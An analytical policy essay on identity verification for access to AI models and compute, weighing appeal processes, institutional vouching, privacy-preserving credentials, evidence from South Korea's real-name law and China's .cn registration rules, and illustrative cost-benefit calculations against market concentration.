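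Staff time is the main cost of reviewing appeals. If a review takes 15 minutes at $50 an hour, the 1,085 appeals in the example cost about $13,600, or $16 for each honest person restored. A company that earns $200 from an ordinary customer should be willing to pay that. At the same pace, Anthropic's 398,000 appeals would take nearly 100,000 hours, or about 100 people working for six months. Automatic retries would remove much of the review work caused by failed identity checks, since a second try usually works at Anthropic.

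AI companies let users appeal more often than they say how long the wait will be. In *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, Anthropic promises a reply "as soon as we can". In the OpenAI forum thread *Organization Verification failed after identity verification*, one user was able to verify again after three or four months and guessed that the system resets itself. Another user there feared falling behind competitors in the meantime. Announcing a fixed wait of, say, seven days would put no extra burden on OpenAI and would let a small company plan.

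The company's deadline for deciding appeals also needs a consequence if it is missed. Sending overdue appeals to a senior reviewer, and giving applicants limited access until the reviewer decides, would be safer than automatic approval. With automatic approval, abusers could flood the queue and wait.

### Vouching by universities

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes that scientists get access to biological AI tools through their institutions. A university, hospital or company laboratory would confirm who the researcher is and what the work is for, and the company hosting the tool would keep a list of institutions it trusts. Institutions could also sponsor visiting scholars and independent researchers, and would be responsible for them. This would help a student with no passport, and anyone whose face or ID card can't be read by identity-checking software.

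Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a plan in which the head of a laboratory at an academic or non-profit institution goes through verification and can then add the laboratory's researchers. If all ten members of a laboratory had to pass a check that wrongly rejects 10.5 per cent of people, the chance that at least one would be wrongly rejected would be 67 per cent (1 − 0.895^10). Under the plan, the company doesn't check the other nine itself, but the head of the laboratory sees them every week.

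Vouching also adds a second gatekeeper. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) describes a case from Lavinda's own laboratory, which had received 25 places on such a plan. The university required a review of even free AI tools. Lavinda asked for one, received an automatic ticket and had heard nothing more after 18 days, or by the time the paper came out. This is a single case, but nothing about it is unusual. Lavinda proposes an inexpensive fix, in which universities would publish who decides, what evidence they need, how long a decision takes and how to appeal.

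The case also undermines one part of Feldman and colleagues' proposal, which treats an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a further sign that the person is risky. Under their scheme, an institution that repeatedly vouches for people who cause trouble could lose access for everyone there. A university with 2,000 researchers has little reason to risk that for one outsider, however harmless. If it refused for this reason, it would be over-complying, as banks do, and the tool's host would then treat the refusal as evidence against the applicant.

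The larger objection is that vouching favours institutions that are already known. Lavinda read ten academic access programmes twice with AI assistance and found both times that five admit only certain types of institution. OpenAI's *Trusted access for life sciences* requires an organisational affiliation that the company can verify, and its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that already have service agreements with it. Feldman and colleagues see little reason for people outside any institution to use tools that could design a pandemic pathogen. That is reasonable for those tools, since testing a design takes a laboratory, but it doesn't justify requiring affiliation for a coding model, which a lone programmer can use on a laptop.

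Networks of universities could help more legitimate users get access. A consortium in Connecticut already runs a programme that gives researchers credits for AI computing. A similar network in West Africa could vouch for universities that OpenAI's reviewers have never dealt with, if OpenAI agreed to trust the network.

### Proving one fact at a time

An AI company doesn't need a customer's name, face and address to check that the customer is an adult. *Personhood credentials* (2024) applies this idea to proving that someone is a real person. Similar credentials could prove that the holder is over 18 or lives in a supported country. They would mainly help people who stay away because they don't want to send a company a face scan. They might also have helped the Russian subscriber in New Zealand, if Anthropic was using the passport only to judge where the subscriber lived.

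The company could no longer trace misuse to a name. The issuer could keep the name and disclose it under a court order, which would preserve most of the deterrent but would not reassure a dissident whose government runs the courts.

For now, both OpenAI and Anthropic refuse digital identity cards and mobile driving licences, the digital documents most people would use. This probably makes their checks less accurate too, because software can check the digital signature on such a document instead of judging a photograph of a worn card. The 10 per cent error limit that Temoshok and colleagues set for document software doesn't cover signature checks, because they don't involve photographs. Some countries don't issue digital licences, so companies would have to accept physical cards as well.

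The same idea could apply to computing. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will let a customer prove facts about a training run, such as which safety tests it included, without showing the provider any code or data. Providers can't yet offer this for facts that detailed.

### Several issuers in each region

Because OpenAI and Anthropic both use Persona, a card that Persona's software can't read will probably fail at both. A company that also accepted checks by, say, a Taiwanese bank or a Kenyan telecoms firm would reach people whose documents Persona handles badly. Local firms would also be more likely to speak the applicant's language.

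Abusers would gain as well, because they need to fool only the weakest issuer. Suppose three issuers each reject 10.5 per cent of honest people and 80 per cent of abusers, independently, and applicants may try all three. All three would reject only about 12 of the 9,950 honest people, but the number of abusers stopped would fall from 40 to 26. Real errors are less independent, so the gain for honest people would be smaller. The company would have to audit its issuers and drop the careless ones, and the cost of auditing each one limits how many issuers a small region can expect.

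Sharing the names of people banned for abuse would close some of the gap. Feldman and colleagues propose that hosts of biological AI tools share exclusion lists, so that someone banned by one can't move to the next, and that a human review each case before a suspension. An honest researcher listed by mistake would lose access to all of these tools at once, so the list would need its own appeal process with a deadline.

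### Shared compliance and public compute

Small providers could split the fixed costs of compliance. In the earlier example, a provider with 500 customers and $300,000 a year in fixed costs paid $602 per customer. If 20 such providers shared one compliance office at the same total cost, each would pay $15,000, or $32 per customer including the $2 check. A shared office could also afford a lawyer to judge difficult cases, which a face-matching vendor can't do. That should make providers less inclined to refuse freelancers out of caution, though they would still have some reason to if each pays its own fines. A mistake by the office would also shut an applicant out of all 20 providers. The closest proposal so far is the consortium that the Institute for Security and Technology suggested to the Commerce Department.

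Public compute helps developers directly. The US government's National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource pilot allocates computing power to researchers, who apply to a public programme instead of opening a commercial account. Taxpayers pay for it, and very little safety is lost because the public body knows who its users are. But researchers can't run GPT-6 on a public cluster, only models whose weights are available, and start-ups outside academia may not qualify. Lavinda also found that seven of the ten academic programmes published nothing about whether recipients used what they had received, so it is hard to say how many people these programmes save from exclusion.

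### Publishing the rejection figures

Publishing error rates would help indirectly, by showing regulators, journalists and rival vendors which checks fail honest people and so giving companies a reason to fix them. Temoshok and colleagues already require identity services to publish the results of their face-matching and document tests. Rates from live use would be more informative, because a laboratory test doesn't show what happens to a tired applicant with an old phone.

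A company doesn't know which of its refusals were wrong, but it could estimate the share by having referees re-examine a random sample. If they reviewed 200 refused applicants and found 130 to be genuine, the estimate would be about 65 per cent, give or take seven percentage points. Reviewing 200 cases at an hour each would cost about $10,000.

A company can lower the rate by refusing awkward documents at the outset, so it should also publish how many people it turned away at that stage and how many gave up halfway. A breakdown by document might help forgers, since a card that rarely fails may be one that the software examines lightly. Publishing totals for each country every six months, without the reasons for individual failures, would help them much less.

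## Do the safety gains justify the concentration?

Rejection figures would show how much a check burdens honest people, but not how much harm it prevents, and AI companies have published very little about the harm prevented. Anthropic's count of banned accounts, for example, doesn't show how many of the owners had passed an identity check or came back under another name. The best measurements come from two older rules, one for people commenting on South Korean websites and one for people registering Chinese web addresses.

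### Comments in South Korea

From July 2007, South Korea required its largest websites to verify people before they could post. According to the Constitutional Court of Korea's 2012 decision on the law, most sites used credit-rating agencies, which checked details such as name, resident registration number and mobile phone number. Sites could still show only a nickname, but libel victims had a way to identify the author of a post. The law covered 35 websites in 2007 and 167 in 2010, after the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 users a day.

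Cho and Kim (2012), in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, compared posts on two political forums before and after the law. The share of posts with swear words fell from 5.16 to 3.71 per cent within 60 days on a forum where people used nicknames, whereas it had risen at the same time of year in 2006. The share hardly changed on a newspaper's forum that already displayed real names. This is fairly good evidence that people swear less when someone can trace them, but the fall amounts to about one post in 70. Most large Korean sites already checked identities at sign-up before 2007, so the law may mainly have reminded existing users that they were traceable.

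A study by the Korea Communications Commission, the regulator that enforced the law, found that malicious comments fell by only 0.9 per cent, according to Poynter (2012). Some people may also have stopped posting. Of those who had posted on the nickname forum in the month before the law, 31 per cent posted again in the month after it, compared with 37 per cent a year earlier. The total number of people posting did not fall, because others took their place.

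The court struck the law down unanimously in August 2012. It found no proof that the law had reduced libel, noted that users had moved to overseas services, and said the law discouraged dissent (Lee, 2012, *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*). Storing users' identities had also exposed them to theft. In 2011 hackers allegedly stole the personal details of 35 million people, in a country of about 50 million, from the internet company SK Communications. Inside Privacy's *South Korea plans to end requirements for internet users* says the real-name law made the breach worse.

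### Web addresses in China

Spammers need a constant supply of web addresses because filters block each one soon after it appears in junk email. In 2007 and 2008, anyone could register an address ending in .cn for one yuan, about 15 US cents, with almost no paperwork. Spammers bought them in bulk. On 14 December 2009 the Chinese registry began requiring paper documents and restricted registration by individuals. The lowest price rose to about 69 yuan, or $10.

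Liu, Levchenko and colleagues (2011), in *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*, tracked the addresses that appeared in spam. Spammers stopped registering .cn addresses almost at once, used up their stock over the next six weeks, and switched to Russia's .ru. By mid-January they were registering as many .ru addresses as they had once registered in .cn. Together, the changes in price and paperwork moved the spam to .ru without changing its total volume, but the study can't separate their effects because they happened at about the same time.

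Russia responded with its own rule, which from April 2010 required applicants for .ru addresses to provide a copy of a passport or company registration papers. Brian Krebs thought there was a decent chance that spammers would soon move again (Krebs on Security, 2010). Yet in August, a third of the different addresses that the security firm M86 saw in spam were still .ru, according to eWeek's *Russian Spam Domains Increase After China Tightens Domain Registration Rules*.

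CENTR's *Evolution of .CN Registrations* reports that after the Chinese registry introduced its rule, the share of abusive .cn addresses dropped sharply and trust in .cn recovered. But registrations fell from 13 million to fewer than 4 million. CENTR says most of the lost addresses were illicit. Even if nine in ten were, honest owners would have lost about 900,000. For a time, applicants had to show proof such as a company registration, so a person without a company couldn't easily register. The registry later accepted personal identity cards, which suggests that it had asked for more than it needed.

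Liu and colleagues attribute the result to how cheaply spammers could switch to other kinds of address and how many kinds were available. A .ru address works as well in a spam email as a .cn one, but an AI model that anyone can download may not work as well as the one the abuser was denied, so AI checks could stop more people than the .cn rule did.

### What are attackers using instead?

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. It found that attackers were combining security-testing software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). A reseller passes on access to a company's model, so the person using the model may not be the customer the company checked.

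Neither route requires the attacker to pass an identity check. It's less clear that the checks drove attackers to these routes, since they may have just wanted the cheapest option. The NCSC's findings also don't show how many people gave up after a refusal. If some attackers pay resellers for models that open ones can't match, restricting those models at least raises those attackers' costs.

The NCSC also found that none of the weaknesses under attack were new, and that the tools gave attackers no capability a typical attacker didn't already have. The tools mostly made attacks faster and cheaper. The NCSC said good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen, which would reduce harm without excluding anyone.

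Withdrawing a single model achieves little if others can do the same work, as with the June order against Claude Fable 5. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *AI #173* that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could easily find the same software weaknesses, and Anthropic's own tests support his claim.

The share of abuse that a check really stops is therefore smaller than the share of abusers it turns away:

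share stopped = share of abusers turned away × share of those with no good substitute

If a verification check blocks 80 per cent of abusers, but nine in ten of those blocked find an equally good alternative, it prevents only 8 per cent of the abuse.

### How concentrated is AI already?

Concentration is highest among chipmakers. One firm supplies 86 per cent of AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints. Three firms make the fast memory that sits beside those chips. Their concentration index, the sum of squared market shares described earlier, is 0.42 out of 1, about the same as in a market split equally between two or three firms.

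Cloud computing is less concentrated. Amazon, the largest provider, has about 30 per cent of the world market (*Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, 2026). Frontier models are even less concentrated by one measure, since every provider had less than a fifth of usage on OpenRouter in July 2026. But OpenRouter lets developers switch between many companies' models, so its customers probably spread their work more widely than most people do.

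*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) measures concentration by the relationships between organisations instead of by sales. Its index is 0.054 for chips and computing, equivalent to about 19 equal organisations, and 0.036 for models, equivalent to about 28. These figures probably understate the concentration, because a contract with a tiny start-up can count as much as one with a giant company. The study also finds that concentration has been rising since 2022, even though the number of organisations has grown.

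Identity checks caused very little of the concentration. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to the cost of training, scarce data, competition for talent and users' habit of taking every question to one general-purpose model. A company that can't afford the chips to compete with OpenAI still couldn't afford them if OpenAI stopped checking passports.

Checks could add to concentration among compute providers, where compliance costs fall hardest on small firms. Suppose five large providers each have 18 per cent of the market and 100 small ones share the other 10 per cent. If compliance costs close half of the small providers and their customers move to the large ones, the concentration index, which is the sum of squared market shares, rises from 0.162 to 0.181. That is an increase of only 11 per cent, even though 50 companies have closed. Squaring the shares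 gives small firms almost no weight, so the index is a bad way to measure what happens to them.

Vetted access can also add to concentration by giving established companies better tools. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the organisations that first received Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model together control a significant majority of critical infrastructure in the United States. Choosing them made sense if the aim was to protect as many people as possible, but most were companies that smaller rivals already struggled to compete with.

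### Are a few large companies easier to oversee?

Some concentration may help safety, since inspectors can visit a few hundred pathogen laboratories but not every app developer. If only five companies could build dangerous models, a government would know which companies to contact. A large company also has staff to answer a regulator's questions and enough money to pay for the harm it does.

Reliable evidence from those five companies is hard to get. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model the problem mathematically. An AI company decides how much outsiders can inspect and how much to spend on preventing harm. A customer then decides whether to buy and how closely to monitor the product. The regulator can punish the company only when someone produces evidence. In the model, the company lets outsiders see just enough to satisfy its buyers' rules. Customers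 who would find it expensive to switch couldn't do much about problems, so they have little reason to look for them, and the company therefore spends less on prevention.

In their numerical example, the chance of harm is 60 per cent if the company does nothing.

| Situation | Chance of harm |
|---|---|
| Customers find it hard to switch, and no independent audits | 37% |
| Customers can switch more easily, and no independent audits | 27% |
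| Customers can switch more easily, and independent auditors have strong rights | 0% |

Strong audit rights alone would also bring the chance down to zero in this example, even if customers couldn't easily switch. That result depends on the numbers Burnat and Davidson chose, and nobody has tested the model against real companies. But the mechanism is believable, and it weakens the case for having only a few companies. Companies are easier to oversee when outsiders can collect evidence, and a verification check that excludes independent researchers leaves fewer people to collect it.

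The number of testers matters most for flaws that few people look for. Suppose each outside tester has a 1 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw before a criminal does. With 200 testers, the chance that at least one finds it is 87 per cent (1 − 0.99^200). If a check excludes 150 of them, the chance drops to 39 per cent. With 2,000 testers, excluding three-quarters would hardly matter, because the remaining 500 would still have a more than 99 per cent chance of finding the flaw. A student who speaks a language that the company's staff don't may be one of very few people testing the model in that language.

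Outsiders who can only send questions to a model will miss some flaws, no matter how many people are testing it. Burnat and Davidson cite research showing that a rigorous audit also needs the model's parameters, training data and test records. Open-weight models make the parameters available to everyone, which is one safety argument for them.

### The comparison as a formula

A check is worth having if

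*p* × *H* × *s* > *N* × *L* + *C*

*p* is the yearly chance of the harm without the check, *H* is the size of the harm, and *s* is the share of that harm the check prevents after allowing for substitutes. On the right side, *N* is the number of honest people excluded, *L* is the average loss to each, and *C* is the yearly cost of the extra concentration. For harms that happen all the time, *p* × *H* is the total damage per year. The right side should also include the cost of running the check and the risk of a leak like South Korea's.

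The figures in the next two examples are invented. They show which unknown matters most in each case, not whether any existing check passes.

### Cheap, frequent harms

Suppose a company checks a million applicants for access to a general-purpose model. Of these, 5,000 would each do $5,000 of damage a year through fraud or break-ins, or $25 million in total. The check turns away 4,000 of those 5,000. After retries and appeals, it also excludes 20,000 honest people, each of whom would lose $1,000 a year if they had no substitute.

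| Abusers who find a good substitute | Honest people who find a good substitute | Harm prevented | Loss to honest people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | $10 million | $10 million |
| 90% | 90% | $2 million | $2 million |
| 90% | 50% | $2 million | $10 million |
| 50% | 90% | $10 million | $2 million |

Better substitutes reduce both the benefit and the harm of verification. If honest people and abusers can switch equally easily, the ratio of benefit to harm stays the same however good the open models are. Benefit and harm are exactly equal in the first two rows because of the numbers chosen, and a company with more abusers among its applicants would see a net benefit in both.

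The answer depends on whether abusers or honest users can switch more easily. Abusers can buy access from illegal resellers, which honest people mostly refuse to do. An honest developer may also have built a product around one model, or have clients who insist on it. The third row therefore seems closer to the truth than the fourth, and the harms of concentration would make the result worse. Broad identity checks look like a poor way to prevent ordinary fraud and hacking. Checking only accounts that have already behaved suspiciously would work much better.

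This could change if attacks become much more damaging. On 3 November the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). If each abuser did $50,000 of damage instead of $5,000, the third row would show $20 million of harm prevented against a loss of $10 million.

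### Rare catastrophes

Suppose a check covers only AI tools that could help someone make a pandemic pathogen. The pandemic would kill a million people, a harm of $5 trillion at $5 million per death. The check stops a fifth of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. It also wrongly excludes 200 researchers, who each lose $50,000 a year, for a total of $10 million a year.

| Chance of the catastrophe in a year without the check | Expected harm prevented each year | Loss to excluded researchers |
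|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | $10 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | $10 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1 million | $10 million |

The answer depends almost entirely on the chance of the catastrophe, which nobody can measure because it hasn't happened. Two well-informed people's estimates could easily differ by a factor of 100. Doubling the number of excluded researchers, or halving what each one loses, would change the answer much less.

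Excluding researchers could also make a pandemic worse by delaying a vaccine, as critics of the American pathogen rules feared. In this example, the chance of a pandemic falls to 80 per cent of its original level, so a pandemic would have to do 25 per cent more harm for the expected loss to stay the same. Excluding 200 people would probably not do that much damage, though excluding a whole country's laboratories might.

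Open-weight models matter more here than in the fraud example. If anyone could download a tool that gave the same help, the check would stop almost nobody and fail in every row. Nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, so the check could lose its value in a day. Until such a tool is available, a narrow check on the most dangerous tools is easy to defend. Extending it to all cloud customers would exclude many more people and probably stop few additional attempts.

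The cost of concentration, *C*, could also come from a rare catastrophe. Suppose a system of checks added a one-in-a-million chance per year that a single company or government would gain irreversible power, and that the loss were worth $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output. The expected cost would be $100 million a year, enough to cancel the benefit in the second row. This estimate is no better founded than the chance of a pandemic, but anyone who includes one unmeasurable danger in the calculation has to consider the other.

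### Who supports which checks?

Egan and Heim make the strongest case for overseeing compute, largely by comparing their scheme with cruder controls. Once a chip has left the country, the seller can't retrieve it or control how its owner uses it, whereas a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time. In 2023 a bill in Congress would have banned Chinese customers from using controlled chips through the cloud. Egan and Heim argued that under a ban American providers would lose business and China would be pushed to build its own systems, while checking customers would let most of them continue. Without such checks, a developer in a suspect country may have no access at all.

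Their scheme would also help officials check whether the companies building the most powerful models kept their safety promises.

Defenders of open models and competition want people to be able to use AI without a company's continuing permission. In October 2026, Giandana Gigena's *Openness in AI development*, written for the digital-rights group Access Now, presented openness as a way to gain long-term independence and give ordinary people more control over AI. The June order supports this argument, because it would not have affected a company running a downloaded model on its own chips.

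Quirke and colleagues, several of whom work for Martian, a company in this field, propose that software send each question to the most suitable of thousands of models, rather than to one of a few huge ones. Independent "judge" systems would grade the models on qualities such as accuracy and legality. Small developers could then compete by being the best at one thing. The proposal would also weaken most access checks, since a user refused by one company could use many others.

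A third group accepts checks on the most capable models but wants published rules. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) observes that the June executive order rules out mandatory licensing yet lays the groundwork for a mandatory system. Mowshowitz's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, written later that month, criticises officials for choosing users one by one and hopes for "a predictable and formal set of procedures". This group can argue that a small lab loses almost nothing if published rules clearly exempt it. But, as with GPT-5.6, the lab may still wait longer than its rivals to use the covered companies' models.

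Egan and Heim, like the third group, would leave small developers alone. They differ from that group mostly on whether to check a developer when it rents the chips or when it releases the model.

### What do they disagree about?

Some of the disagreement is about how much abusers can already do with open-weight models. If a downloaded model is nearly as useful to them as a restricted one, checks by OpenAI or Anthropic mostly inconvenience honest people. Checking compute providers doesn't fully solve this, because Egan and Heim's scheme was designed to cover the computing used to train models, not to run them. An attacker who rents a few chips to run a finished model would be far below the scheme's threshold. The NCSC's findings favour the defenders of open models on ordinary hacking but don't cover pathogens, where a small difference in ability between models could matter a great deal.

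The size of the worst harm matters too, but people who agree about it can still disagree about checks. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote the Foundation for American Innovation essay that criticised the administration's unknown requirements. SmarterX notes that he was about to join OpenAI, though he said the views were his own. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Ball called the use of AI for bioweapons research "a real threat model, obviously". But he also worries about the imbalance of power if AI companies become worth $50 trillion each.

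The answer also depends on who would run the checks. The Brennan Center wants oversight of AI but doubts that the Trump administration can provide it because, it says, the administration has gutted agencies, contradicted itself on regulation and proved open to outside interests. Quirke and colleagues distrust the companies, which they say have a reason to under-report risks so that they can release models sooner. People who trust neither will prefer open models even at some risk, while those who trust a government to publish its rules, hear appeals and check only frontier models can accept much more checking. The June order against Anthropic gave people some reason to hesitate before trusting a government that far.
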